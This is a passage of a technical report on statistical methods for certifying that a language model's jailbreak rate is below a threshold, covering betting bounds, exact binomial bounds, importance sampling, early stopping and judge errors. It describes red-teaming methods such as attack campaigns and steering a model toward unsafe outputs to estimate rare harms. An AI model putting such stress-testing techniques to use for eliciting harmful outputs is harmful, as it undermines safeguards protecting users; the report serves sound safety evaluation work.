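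### Betting that the rate is low

A newer family of bounds avoids estimating the variance separately. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, treat a test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each response, that the outcomes average less than τ. If the size of the bet is b, an outcome X multiplies the gambler's money by

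1 + b(τ − X).

The gambler's money grows slightly after each harmless response and shrinks after each harmful one. The gambler may base b on earlier outcomes but not on the next one, and b must be small enough that the money never becomes negative.

If the true mean is τ or more, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit with any betting strategy. The gambler's wealth over time, called the wealth process, is then a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, such a process starting from 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. An evaluator with δ = 0.05 can therefore certify the model once the gambler's initial $1 has grown to $20.

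*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes the version for a fixed number of outcomes, which needs only Markov's inequality applied to the gambler's final wealth. Ville's inequality holds at every point in the run, so the evaluator can also stop early. To get an upper confidence bound instead of testing one threshold, the evaluator runs the same game for every possible mean. The bound is the highest mean for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ.

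For a threshold of 1% and a bet of 0.5, each harmless response multiplies the money by 1.005. After 300 harmless responses the gambler has $4.46. A fully harmful response then multiplies this by 0.505, leaving $2.25, and the gambler needs 438 more harmless responses to reach $20. The run takes 739 prompts, compared with 601 with no harmful response. A partial answer with a score of 0.25 would multiply the money by 0.88, so the gambler would recover the loss after 26 harmless responses.

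| Bet b | Factor for a harmless response | Factor for a fully harmful response | Prompts needed with no harmful response | Prompts needed with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.505 | 601 | 739 |
| 0.9 | 1.009 | 0.109 | 335 | 583 |
| 1.0101 (the maximum) | 1.0101 | 0 | 299 | No number is enough |

If no response is harmful, betting the maximum requires no more prompts than the exact calculation, but a single harmful response reduces the gambler's wealth to zero. Smaller bets leave the gambler some wealth after a harmful response, but that wealth grows more slowly. A good strategy adapts the bet to the outcomes so far, raising it when they vary little.

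The advantage is large for graded scores. With a threshold of 6% and the model that gives vague answers to a fifth of the prompts, the best constant bet is about 0.88. If the observed scores again match the true proportions, the gambler reaches $20 after about 660 prompts, while the empirical Bernstein bound needs 2,109. Even a poorly chosen bet of 0.5 takes about 810. Bernstein's formula would need 799 if the evaluator knew the variance, so betting is roughly as good as knowing it.

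The difference is smaller in very large samples, where the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is negligible. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the margin of one of their own intervals approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), the same as if the variance were known. The two-sided interval of Maurer and Pontil has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), so at 95% confidence it needs about 19% more outcomes for the same margin.

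Betting proofs, like the derivations in the last section, multiply factors together. The factors in a betting proof have an expected value of exactly 1 when the true mean is τ, while the exponential factors in Hoeffding's proof have an expected value of at most 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give this slack in Hoeffding's factors as one reason why his bound is loose. However, betting usually provides no simple formula for the number of prompts, so an evaluator has to plan by simulation. With an adaptive strategy, the result can also depend on the order of the outcomes.

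### A comparison of the bounds on language-model data

Kotte compared Hoeffding's bound, the empirical Bernstein bound and a betting bound on language model outputs for tasks other than jailbreaking. Six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters picked out names in text, answered questions, classified inputs and extracted data as JSON, using eight datasets. The loss was pass-or-fail for question answering and classification, and graded for the other two tasks.

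The method, conformal risk control, lets a model answer only when a confidence score is above a cut-off. It tries cut-offs from the strictest downwards and stops at the first one where the upper bound on the average loss exceeds a chosen target, which corresponds to τ. Kotte used 60% of each dataset for this, kept 40% to check the result, and set δ to 0.1.

The betting bound used bets between 0 and 0.5, computed from the average of the earlier losses. To keep the result from depending on a lucky order, Kotte ran each game in 22 orders fixed in advance and kept the smallest final amount.

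Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with strict targets of 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and betting 80. The empirical Bernstein bound certified every combination that Hoeffding's bound did, and betting certified every combination that empirical Bernstein did. The same nesting held in five random splits of the data. In the main split, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the held-out data.

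Most configurations failed with every bound because the models made too many errors. On the seven datasets other than JSON extraction, the average loss ranged from 33% to 80%. If the average loss μ is above the target α, a model can meet the target only by declining at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the cases, however good the bound. With an average loss of 35.6% and a target of 10%, the model must decline at least 28.4% of the cases.

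JSON extraction is the part of the experiment most like a test for rare jailbreaks. Its average loss was 3.3% and its variance was 0.007, about a fifth of the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with the same mean. JSON extraction accounts for 47 of the 51 certificates from Hoeffding's bound and for most of the difference between the bounds.

| Target for JSON extraction | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
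|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 22 | 9 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| 10% | 9 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| 15% | 18 of 22 | 19 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| 20% | 20 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 21 of 22 |

The bounds that adapt to the variance have the largest advantage at the strictest target and almost none at 20%. This agrees with the theory, but the result comes from one dataset of 600 items built from templates, so the exact counts may not carry over to other data.

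At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound certifies more than the empirical Bernstein bound, the reverse of their order at stricter targets. At a 30% target, Kotte could certify 42 of 179 combinations with Hoeffding's bound, 41 with betting and 35 with empirical Bernstein. At a 40% target, the counts were 57, 55 and 48. In one case, a small model had an observed error rate of 21.6% on 222 trivia questions. Hoeffding's upper bound was 29.8%, just below the 30% target, but the empirical Bernstein bound was 31.6%.

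Kotte also derived the lowest target at which this reversal can happen. Hoeffding's bound certifies a model only if the observed rate is below the target by a margin of at least √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The empirical Bernstein bound is worse only if the variance exceeds c, which for pass-or-fail outcomes requires an observed rate above ½(1 − √(1 − 4c)). The lowest target is the sum of that margin and that rate. At 90% confidence and with at least 35 outcomes, it is always at least 16.9%, so the reversal cannot affect an evaluator who certifies jailbreak rates of 1% or less.

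In a side analysis, a fourth bound, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, certified more configurations than the other three. It limits the probability of a low average by comparing it with the binomial distribution, and does not estimate the variance. At the strict targets it certified 94 configurations, including all those that passed with the other bounds. Over five splits, 6 of its 479 certificates failed on the held-out data, well within the allowed 10%. If every score in a run is 0, it bounds the error probability by (1 − τ)ⁿ, so 299 prompts are enough for a threshold of τ = 1%, even if the judge gives graded scores.

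An evaluator who expects almost all scores to be 0 therefore has little reason to estimate the variance. Kotte notes that the empirical Bernstein bound can still be tighter when the variance is close to zero and the mean is close to the target, which happens when a judge gives many responses the same small score.

### Drawing likely failures more often

The bounds so far assume that the evaluator draws prompts from the attack distribution. If jailbreaks are rare, most of those prompts provide little information. Importance sampling more often draws prompts that are likely to jailbreak the model, and corrects for this by giving their outcomes less weight.

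Let P be the attack distribution and Q the distribution the evaluator samples from. Each outcome X gets the weight w = P(prompt)/Q(prompt), so a prompt that Q produces ten times as often as P counts for a tenth as much. The average of wX under Q then has the same expected value as the average of X under P, provided that Q can produce every prompt that might succeed.

If Q almost never produces a prompt that P produces regularly, that prompt gets a very large weight, and a single success on it would change the estimate substantially. Evaluators prevent this with a defensive mixture, which takes a share a of the draws from the suspect prompts and the rest from P. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − a).

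Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, extended the empirical Bernstein bound to such samples. They divide the weighted outcomes by the largest possible weight, w_max, so that they lie between 0 and 1, apply the bound and multiply back. The margin becomes

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 w_max ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is now the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. Importance sampling can lower the first term but always raises the second.

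Suppose 5% of the prompts in the attack distribution are suspect, for example because they combine two jailbreaks. Suspect prompts succeed 1% of the time and the others never do, so the true rate is 0.05%. The table gives the number of prompts needed at 95% confidence. The last two columns assume that the rate and variance measured in the test equal the true values.

| Share of draws from suspect prompts only | Largest weight | No harmful output, threshold 0.1% | Observed rate 0.05%, threshold 0.1% | Observed rate 0.05%, threshold 0.06% |
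|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8,609 | 42,100 | 527,000 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 9,565 | 31,800 | 286,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 17,216 | 42,100 | 269,000 |

When a run has no failures, importance sampling increases the number of prompts needed. An evaluator who takes half of the draws from the suspect prompts needs twice as many draws in total, because only the other half covers the rest of the distribution at its normal frequency. Importance sampling reduces the number of prompts when there are some failures and the gap to the threshold is small enough that the first term dominates. At the 0.1% threshold, mild oversampling reduces the number by about a quarter, but heavy oversampling doesn't reduce it at all.

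These figures assume that every failure is among the suspect prompts. When half the draws come from that group, a failure inside it has a weight of about 0.095 and one outside it has a weight of 2, so a few failures outside are enough to undo most of the gain.

| Share of failures outside the suspect group | Variance compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
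| 50% | 1.05 |

The bound remains valid in all these cases because w_max allows for failures anywhere. Dropping the defensive mixture removes that protection. If Q never produces prompts outside the suspect group, the test cannot detect failures on them, and the estimated jailbreak rate can be low even for a model that regularly fails on those prompts.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on control systems rather than language models. In a simulation of one car braking behind another, nearly all failures lay in a small region that their algorithm had learned, and the bound approached the true failure rate of 0.845% much faster than a binomial bound from ordinary sampling. In a simulated quadrotor, the learned region missed some of the failures. After a million samples, the upper bounds were 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it, for a true rate of about 1.37%. They gave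 the learned region a share of only 15% in that test, because larger shares help only if the region is accurate.

### Importance sampling for language models

Kim, Gu and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models that almost always answer correctly in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a variant as a failure if the majority of a model's K responses were wrong, with K between 4 and 24.

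The failures were concentrated on particular values in the problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. In a problem about a fruit harvest, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field's area was 35.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn where to sample. It starts with all variants equally likely and runs for ten rounds. In each round, the evaluator draws a batch, keeps the variants on which the model failed, and moves the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards the names and numbers in those failures. The final distribution is a defensive mixture in which 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws come from the original uniform distribution. They measured success by how many times fewer draws this took than uniform sampling to reach a confidence interval of the same width, counting the draws used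 for learning.

| Model and template | K | Estimated failure rate | Reduction in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 16 | 2.59% | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 0 | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 0 | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 times |

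The 156-fold reduction is exceptional; the next largest for any other template or model is about 17-fold. Larger values of K usually gave better results, because voting removes random errors and leaves those that a particular input causes every time. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well for single responses, which jailbreak tests usually count.

Their intervals would not serve as certificates either, because they rely on the normal approximation, which can be too optimistic when a sample contains few failures or very unequal weights. The researchers computed the true rate from a very large sample and counted only settings in which about 99% of the intervals contained it. An evaluator certifying a new model doesn't know the true rate and so can't make this check. The bound of Dietrich and colleagues would be valid, but if only 10% of the draws come from the original distribution,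 w_max is 10. A clean run would then take 86,075 prompts for a threshold of 0.1%, ten times as many as ordinary sampling.

The method also needs failures to update its sampling distribution, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a batch of 1,000 draws contains a failure only about 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues found no failures for several pairs of model and template, and left those pairs out of the comparison. For these they report an exact upper bound of 0.00053%, based on a million draws. But the draws reused stored responses to about 100,000 variants, so they contain less information than a million fresh ones.

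To use this method on jailbreaks, an evaluator must know how likely each prompt is under both distributions. That is easy if the attack prompts combine a technique, a request and a language from fixed lists, and much harder if people or models write them freely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over inputs to language models. It looks for rare events among the model's internal activations instead, partly because text is discrete and hard to vary gradually.

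The evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and oversample harmful responses to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this by sampling from an unsafe version of the model being tested. To create this version, the paper computes the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, and adds a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model generates a response. The paper then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To keep the weights moderate, it mixes the two models or switches back to the original after the first few words.

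With this method they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than with ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's activations and word probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. It also reduces the number of responses needed for each prompt, but not the number of prompts. They found that harmless-looking rewrites of a query can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so even a very precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the average over an attack distribution.

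## Exact bounds for pass-or-fail outcomes, tolerated failures and early stopping

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities hold for any outcomes between 0 and 1, so they require more prompts than a method specific to pass-or-fail outcomes. If every outcome is 0 or 1 and the outcomes are independent, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the evaluator can calculate the error probability instead of bounding it.

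### Clean runs and the rule of three

A model with true rate p gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among the models that should not pass, one exactly at the threshold has the best chance of a clean run. A run with no failures therefore certifies the threshold τ if (1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ L / (−ln(1 − τ)).

For a threshold of 1%, this is 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 prompts. The last three columns give the sample sizes from the inequalities as multiples of the exact size.

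| Threshold τ | Exact number of prompts | Maurer | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times | 50 times |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times | 500 times |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times | 5,000 times |

Bernstein's inequality gets the scaling right and costs a constant factor, while Hoeffding's gets the scaling wrong.

The constant factor comes from replacing exp(−sX) with a simpler expression, not from the exponential method itself. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the mean of exp(−sX) is 1 − p + p·exp(−s), which approaches 1 − p as s grows, so the method can reproduce (1 − p)ⁿ exactly. Maurer's proof replaces exp(−sX) with 1 − x + x²/2, where x = sX. This expression starts to rise once x exceeds 1, so a large s no longer helps.

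Since −ln(1 − τ) is slightly more than τ, L/τ prompts are always enough. At 95% confidence L is 2.996, so an evaluator needs about 3/τ prompts. Equivalently, n prompts with no jailbreaks give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. By 520 prompts the two differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, and the rule always gives the higher, safer bound. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

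### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose k of the n prompts produce harmful outputs. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which a model would produce k or fewer harmful outputs with probability δ. At any higher rate, a count that low would be even less likely.

The bound falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that a model with that rate would produce that count or a lower one less than δ of the time. Such counts have a total probability of at most δ, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. *COIN* (2025) uses this argument to prove an error guarantee for a method that lets a model answer only the questions it is likely to get right.

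With 2 harmful responses in 500, an observed rate of 0.4%, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 1.25%. The empirical Bernstein bound for the same run is 2.9% and Hoeffding's is 5.9%.

Because failures come in whole numbers, the actual error probability is usually somewhat below δ. An evaluator with the 520 prompts of AdvBench and a threshold of 1% can tolerate one failure, which gives an error probability of 3.4%. Tolerating two would raise it to 10.8%.

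The usual error bar, based on the normal distribution, is unsafe for rare failures. It multiplies the estimated standard deviation by a constant, so its width is zero after a run with no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-prompt runs contain no failures and give an upper bound of 0%. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, simulated several bounds a million times per setting and found that the normal bound can miss the true mean too often, especially when that mean is small.

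### Why a plan should tolerate some failures

The smallest plan, with no tolerated failures, takes about L/τ prompts, and a model with true rate p passes it with probability about δ^(p/τ). To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1/58 of the threshold, so the plan rejects many good models.

Factories face the same problem when they inspect a sample from a shipment. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes a sampling plan by two numbers, the sample size and the largest number of defective items that still allows acceptance. The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of acceptance for each true defect rate. An evaluator can use this curve to check that bad models rarely pass and that good ones usually do.

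For a threshold of 0.5%, the following plans all keep the error probability at or below 5%.

| Tolerated failures | Prompts | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 1,549 | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 98% | 57% |

Tolerating three failures instead of none takes 2.6 times as many prompts and reduces the chance of rejecting the model with a 0.1% rate from 45% to 7%. The model with a rate of half the threshold is still hard to certify, because an 80% chance of certifying it takes roughly 4,000 prompts.

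The exact calculation also allows more failures for the same number of prompts. The plan from Bernstein's inequality for this threshold took 2,363 prompts and tolerated two failures, so the model with a 0.1% jailbreak rate would pass only 58% of the time. With the same number of prompts, the binomial distribution allows five failures, which raises that model's chance of passing to 97%.

A few failures in a large run can be evidence of safety. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on 520 prompts, where the expected number of harmful outputs is about five and about three, respectively. Seeing only one harmful output divides the odds of the 1% rate relative to the 0.5% rate by about 7, and seeing none divides them by about 14.

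### Nearly exact bounds for graded scores

If a judge gives scores between 0 and 1, their sum no longer follows a binomial distribution. But pass-or-fail outcomes are close to the worst case, so the evaluator can still use a slightly weakened version of the exact calculation.

The curve exp(−sX) bends upwards, so between X = 0 and X = 1 it never rises above the straight line 1 − X + X·exp(−s). Its mean is therefore at most 1 − p + p·exp(−s), the value for pass-or-fail outcomes with the same mean. Putting this into the exponential method and choosing the best s gives the Chernoff-KL bound. The probability that a model with true mean p has an observed mean of r or less, for r below p, is at most exp(−n·kl(r, p)), where

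kl(r, p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

Here kl is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between two pass-or-fail outcomes. For r = 0, the bound is exactly (1 − p)ⁿ. Bates and colleagues note that kl(r, p) is at least 2(p − r)², and that replacing kl(r, p) with 2(p − r)² gives the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality.

The Bentkus inequality limits the same probability to at most e (about 2.718) times the binomial probability of nr or fewer failures, with nr rounded up. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is the smaller of the two limits. *Learn then Test* (2021), a method for choosing a model's settings with a guaranteed error rate, uses this bound as a p-value for the hypothesis that the average loss is too high.

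The next table gives the number of prompts needed for a threshold of 0.5% when the scores add up to 2, for example from two complete failures.

| Bound | Prompts | Valid for graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simple form | 60,713 | Yes |
| Bernstein with τ(1 − τ) | 2,250 | Yes |
| Maurer | 1,915 | Yes |
| Chernoff-KL | 1,535 | Yes |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 1,523 | Yes |
| Exact binomial | 1,258 | No |

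Kotte proves that the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound certifies every case that Hoeffding's simple bound does, whatever the variance. Its rate of wrong certificates also comes closer to the permitted maximum, δ. In 400,000 simulated runs with the true risk exactly at the target and δ set to 10%, it gave a wrong certificate at most 7.7% of the time.

This bound is weak for graded scores because it treats them as if they varied as much as pass-or-fail outcomes. With a threshold of 6%, certifying the model that gives vague answers to a fifth of the prompts takes roughly 2,500 prompts with this bound and about 660 with a betting bound. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, a betting bound beat the others for every graded distribution they tried and roughly matched Hoeffding-Bentkus for pass-or-fail outcomes. They recommend betting for graded losses and the exact binomial bound for pass-or-fail ones.

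### How rare a failure a benchmark can rule out

When a pass-or-fail test has no failures, the exact number of prompts required grows as 3/τ, and no choice of bound can reduce it. Kaur tabulates the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful output. The column for 520 prompts corresponds to AdvBench, and the largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100 prompts.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
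|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

From this Kaur derives a harm rate below which no feasible benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety. The argument compares an elevated rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. Observing n prompts without a failure multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ. Halving those odds takes about 1.4/p prompts, so a benchmark limited to 100,000 prompts cannot halve them for rates below about 1 in 72,000.

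Kaur's criterion differs from a confidence bound, and its boundary depends on how much evidence is required. Cutting the odds tenfold takes about 4.6/p prompts, so with 100,000 prompts the boundary is near 1 in 22,000. Cutting them a hundredfold moves it to near 1 in 11,000. If none of the 100,000 prompts produces a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 33,000. Any run gives some upper bound, but for very rare harms that bound is far above the rate that matters.

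The result assumes a fixed scoring rule, roughly independent trials with the same harm rate, and prompts that do not adapt to the model's answers. The arithmetic is sound under these assumptions, but the ceiling of 100,000 prompts is a judgment about cost. Language models can write prompts cheaply, and using ten times as many lowers the boundary by a factor of ten. Making a million nearly independent prompts is harder, because prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

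Kaur also describes two ways to cross the boundary without more prompts. One is to use a judge that counts borderline answers as harmful, which raises the measured rate and may make a benchmark informative. The other is to have skilled attackers run a whole campaign against the model. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the 90% requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. A campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains.

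### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the harmful behavior. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is above zero.

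They convert each probability q to the score −ln(−ln q). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. A tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

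The tests of the method used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts.

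This is a prediction from a fitted curve, with no error probability δ. It depends on ten data points and on the tail keeping its shape beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude and only with new queries from the same source. A developer can use it to anticipate failures that a clean run would miss, but a low forecast is weaker evidence than an upper confidence bound.

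### Stopping when the results look good

All the sample sizes above assume that the evaluator fixes the number of prompts in advance. Suppose instead that an evaluator with a threshold of 1% plans to run 299 prompts and sees one failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 prompts, so the evaluator runs 174 more. The evaluator extends the test to 628 prompts after a second failure and to 773 after a third.

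Each of these plans has an error probability of at most 5% on its own, but together they give a model with a true rate of exactly 1% four chances to pass. It passes at the first check with probability 5.0%, and the later checks add 2.6%, 1.8% and 1.4%. The total is 10.7%, more than twice the stated error. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches 100% if an evaluator keeps repeating a fixed-size analysis as data arrive.

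Early stopping needs a correction only when it is used to certify a model. Under a plan that tolerates three failures, the evaluator can stop and reject the model at the fourth failure without a correction, because no later result could change the decision.

An evaluator who plans a few checks in advance can divide the error probability among them. Four checks at 1.25% each keep the total at or below 5%, but passing the first check with no failures then takes 437 prompts instead of 299. To check after every prompt, the evaluator needs an anytime-valid bound, which holds at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability 1 − δ and so remains valid whenever the evaluator stops.

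One way to get such a bound is to widen a fixed-size margin slightly. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's margin with a slowly growing term,

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)),

and samples responses until the resulting interval lies entirely on one side of the permitted rate. For failure rates near 50%, the added term grows slightly too slowly for the guarantee to hold over an unlimited run. For rare failures the margin, like Hoeffding's own, is far wider than necessary. A clean run would need about 32,300 prompts for a threshold of 1%.

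Betting works much better here because the wealth process is already valid at every point in the run. At the same threshold, a constant bet of 0.9 needs 335 prompts with no failures and 583 with one. The fixed plans need 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time requires between 12% and 23% more prompts in these cases.

### Cer-Eval and CELEUS

Early stopping can also reduce the number of prompts needed for ordinary benchmarks. Cer-Eval estimates a model's average score to within a chosen error. It divides the test questions into groups in which the model's scores vary little, using a nearest-neighbor classifier on numerical representations of the questions. It then draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, and stops once the interval is narrow enough.

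Wang and colleagues report that Cer-Eval matched the accuracy of a full evaluation of GPT-4o with 20% to 40% fewer questions. The saving depended on the dataset and the permitted error. On the MMLU knowledge test and the MATH problems, it was 30% to 40% when the permitted error was 1.5 times the error Hoeffding's inequality gives for the full dataset, but 5% to 10% when the permitted error equalled it. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' written answers, the saving was about 10% at the larger permitted error.

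They also show that if the evaluator knows only that the losses are bounded, the number of questions sequential checking needs for an error of ε grows as (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε², and no method can improve on this rate. The ln ln(1/ε) term is small, rising only from 1.5 to 2.2 as ε falls from 1% to 0.01%.

Cer-Eval's guarantee covers groups fixed in advance, but its practical algorithm redraws the groups using the same results it uses to compute the intervals. *CELEUS* (2026) found that on synthetic data, at a nominal error of 5%, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw no such failures in their own experiments, but the synthetic case shows that the 95% guarantee does not hold in general.

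CELEUS uses e-processes, which generalize the wealth process. If the hypothesis under test is true, an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. A smaller model first predicts the score on every question. The method then tends to pick questions where this prediction seems unreliable, and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. In the synthetic test, its intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time.

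| Dataset | Labels needed with ordinary betting | Labels needed with CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

The method needs fewer labels, meaning outcomes that somebody has to judge, but it still runs the tested model on the whole pool of questions. It therefore mainly helps when judging is expensive, for example when people do it.

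CELEUS would need changes before an evaluator could use it to certify rare jailbreaks. Its experiments stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. To cover new questions as well as those in the pool, it adds a Hoeffding margin that shrinks as the pool grows. For these three datasets, with 68,000 to 128,000 questions each, that margin is 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so even an evaluator who labeled every question could not certify a rate below 0.4%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million questions.

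### Choosing a bound

The evaluator should choose the bound before the run. Computing several bounds afterwards and reporting the lowest gives several chances to be wrong, as checking the results repeatedly does. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound can safely take the smaller of its two limits because both apply to the same probability. All the bounds in this table require independent outcomes.

| Outcomes and design | Suitable bound | Practical consequence |
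|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, fixed number of prompts | Clopper-Pearson | Fewest prompts of the fixed-size bounds; choose the tolerated failures in advance |
| Graded, almost all scores 0 | Hoeffding-Bentkus | Same size as the exact bound if the run is clean |
| Graded, many similar small scores | Betting | Far fewer prompts, but the evaluator must plan by simulation |
| Graded with low variance, simple formula wanted | Empirical Bernstein | Worthwhile only with hundreds of prompts or more |
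| Weighted draws from importance sampling | Empirical Bernstein with the largest weight | A clean run takes more prompts than ordinary sampling |
| Any scores, with the option of certifying early | Betting or another e-process | Slightly more prompts than a fixed plan |
| Rare failures, quick estimate by hand | Rule of three for a clean run, otherwise Maurer's 2Lτ/t² | Maurer's formula gives up to about twice the exact size for a clean run |
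| Rates near one half | Hoeffding | The simple formula loses little |

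## Errors by the judge that labels outputs as harmful

Every bound so far applies to the rate of outputs that the judge labels harmful. Because the judge can mislabel outputs, this rate can be well above or below the rate of outputs that are actually harmful.

### False alarms and missed harms

Two numbers describe a pass-or-fail judge. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A flagged output is either a harmful one that the judge caught, which has probability TPR·p, or a harmless one that set off a false alarm, which has probability FPR·(1 − p). So the observed rate tends towards

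TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p).

Suppose the true jailbreak rate is 0.1%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 prompts, the model produces about 10 harmful outputs. The judge flags about 9 of these and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless outputs. The observed rate is then about 0.59%, and about 85% of the flags are false positives.

Using more prompts only makes the estimate of this 0.59% more precise. Even a model that never produced a harmful output would have an observed rate of 0.5%. It would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing the exact plan for a 0.1% threshold, which requires 2,995 prompts with no flagged outputs. An evaluator who relies on the judge's labels alone therefore cannot expect to certify any rate below the false positive rate.

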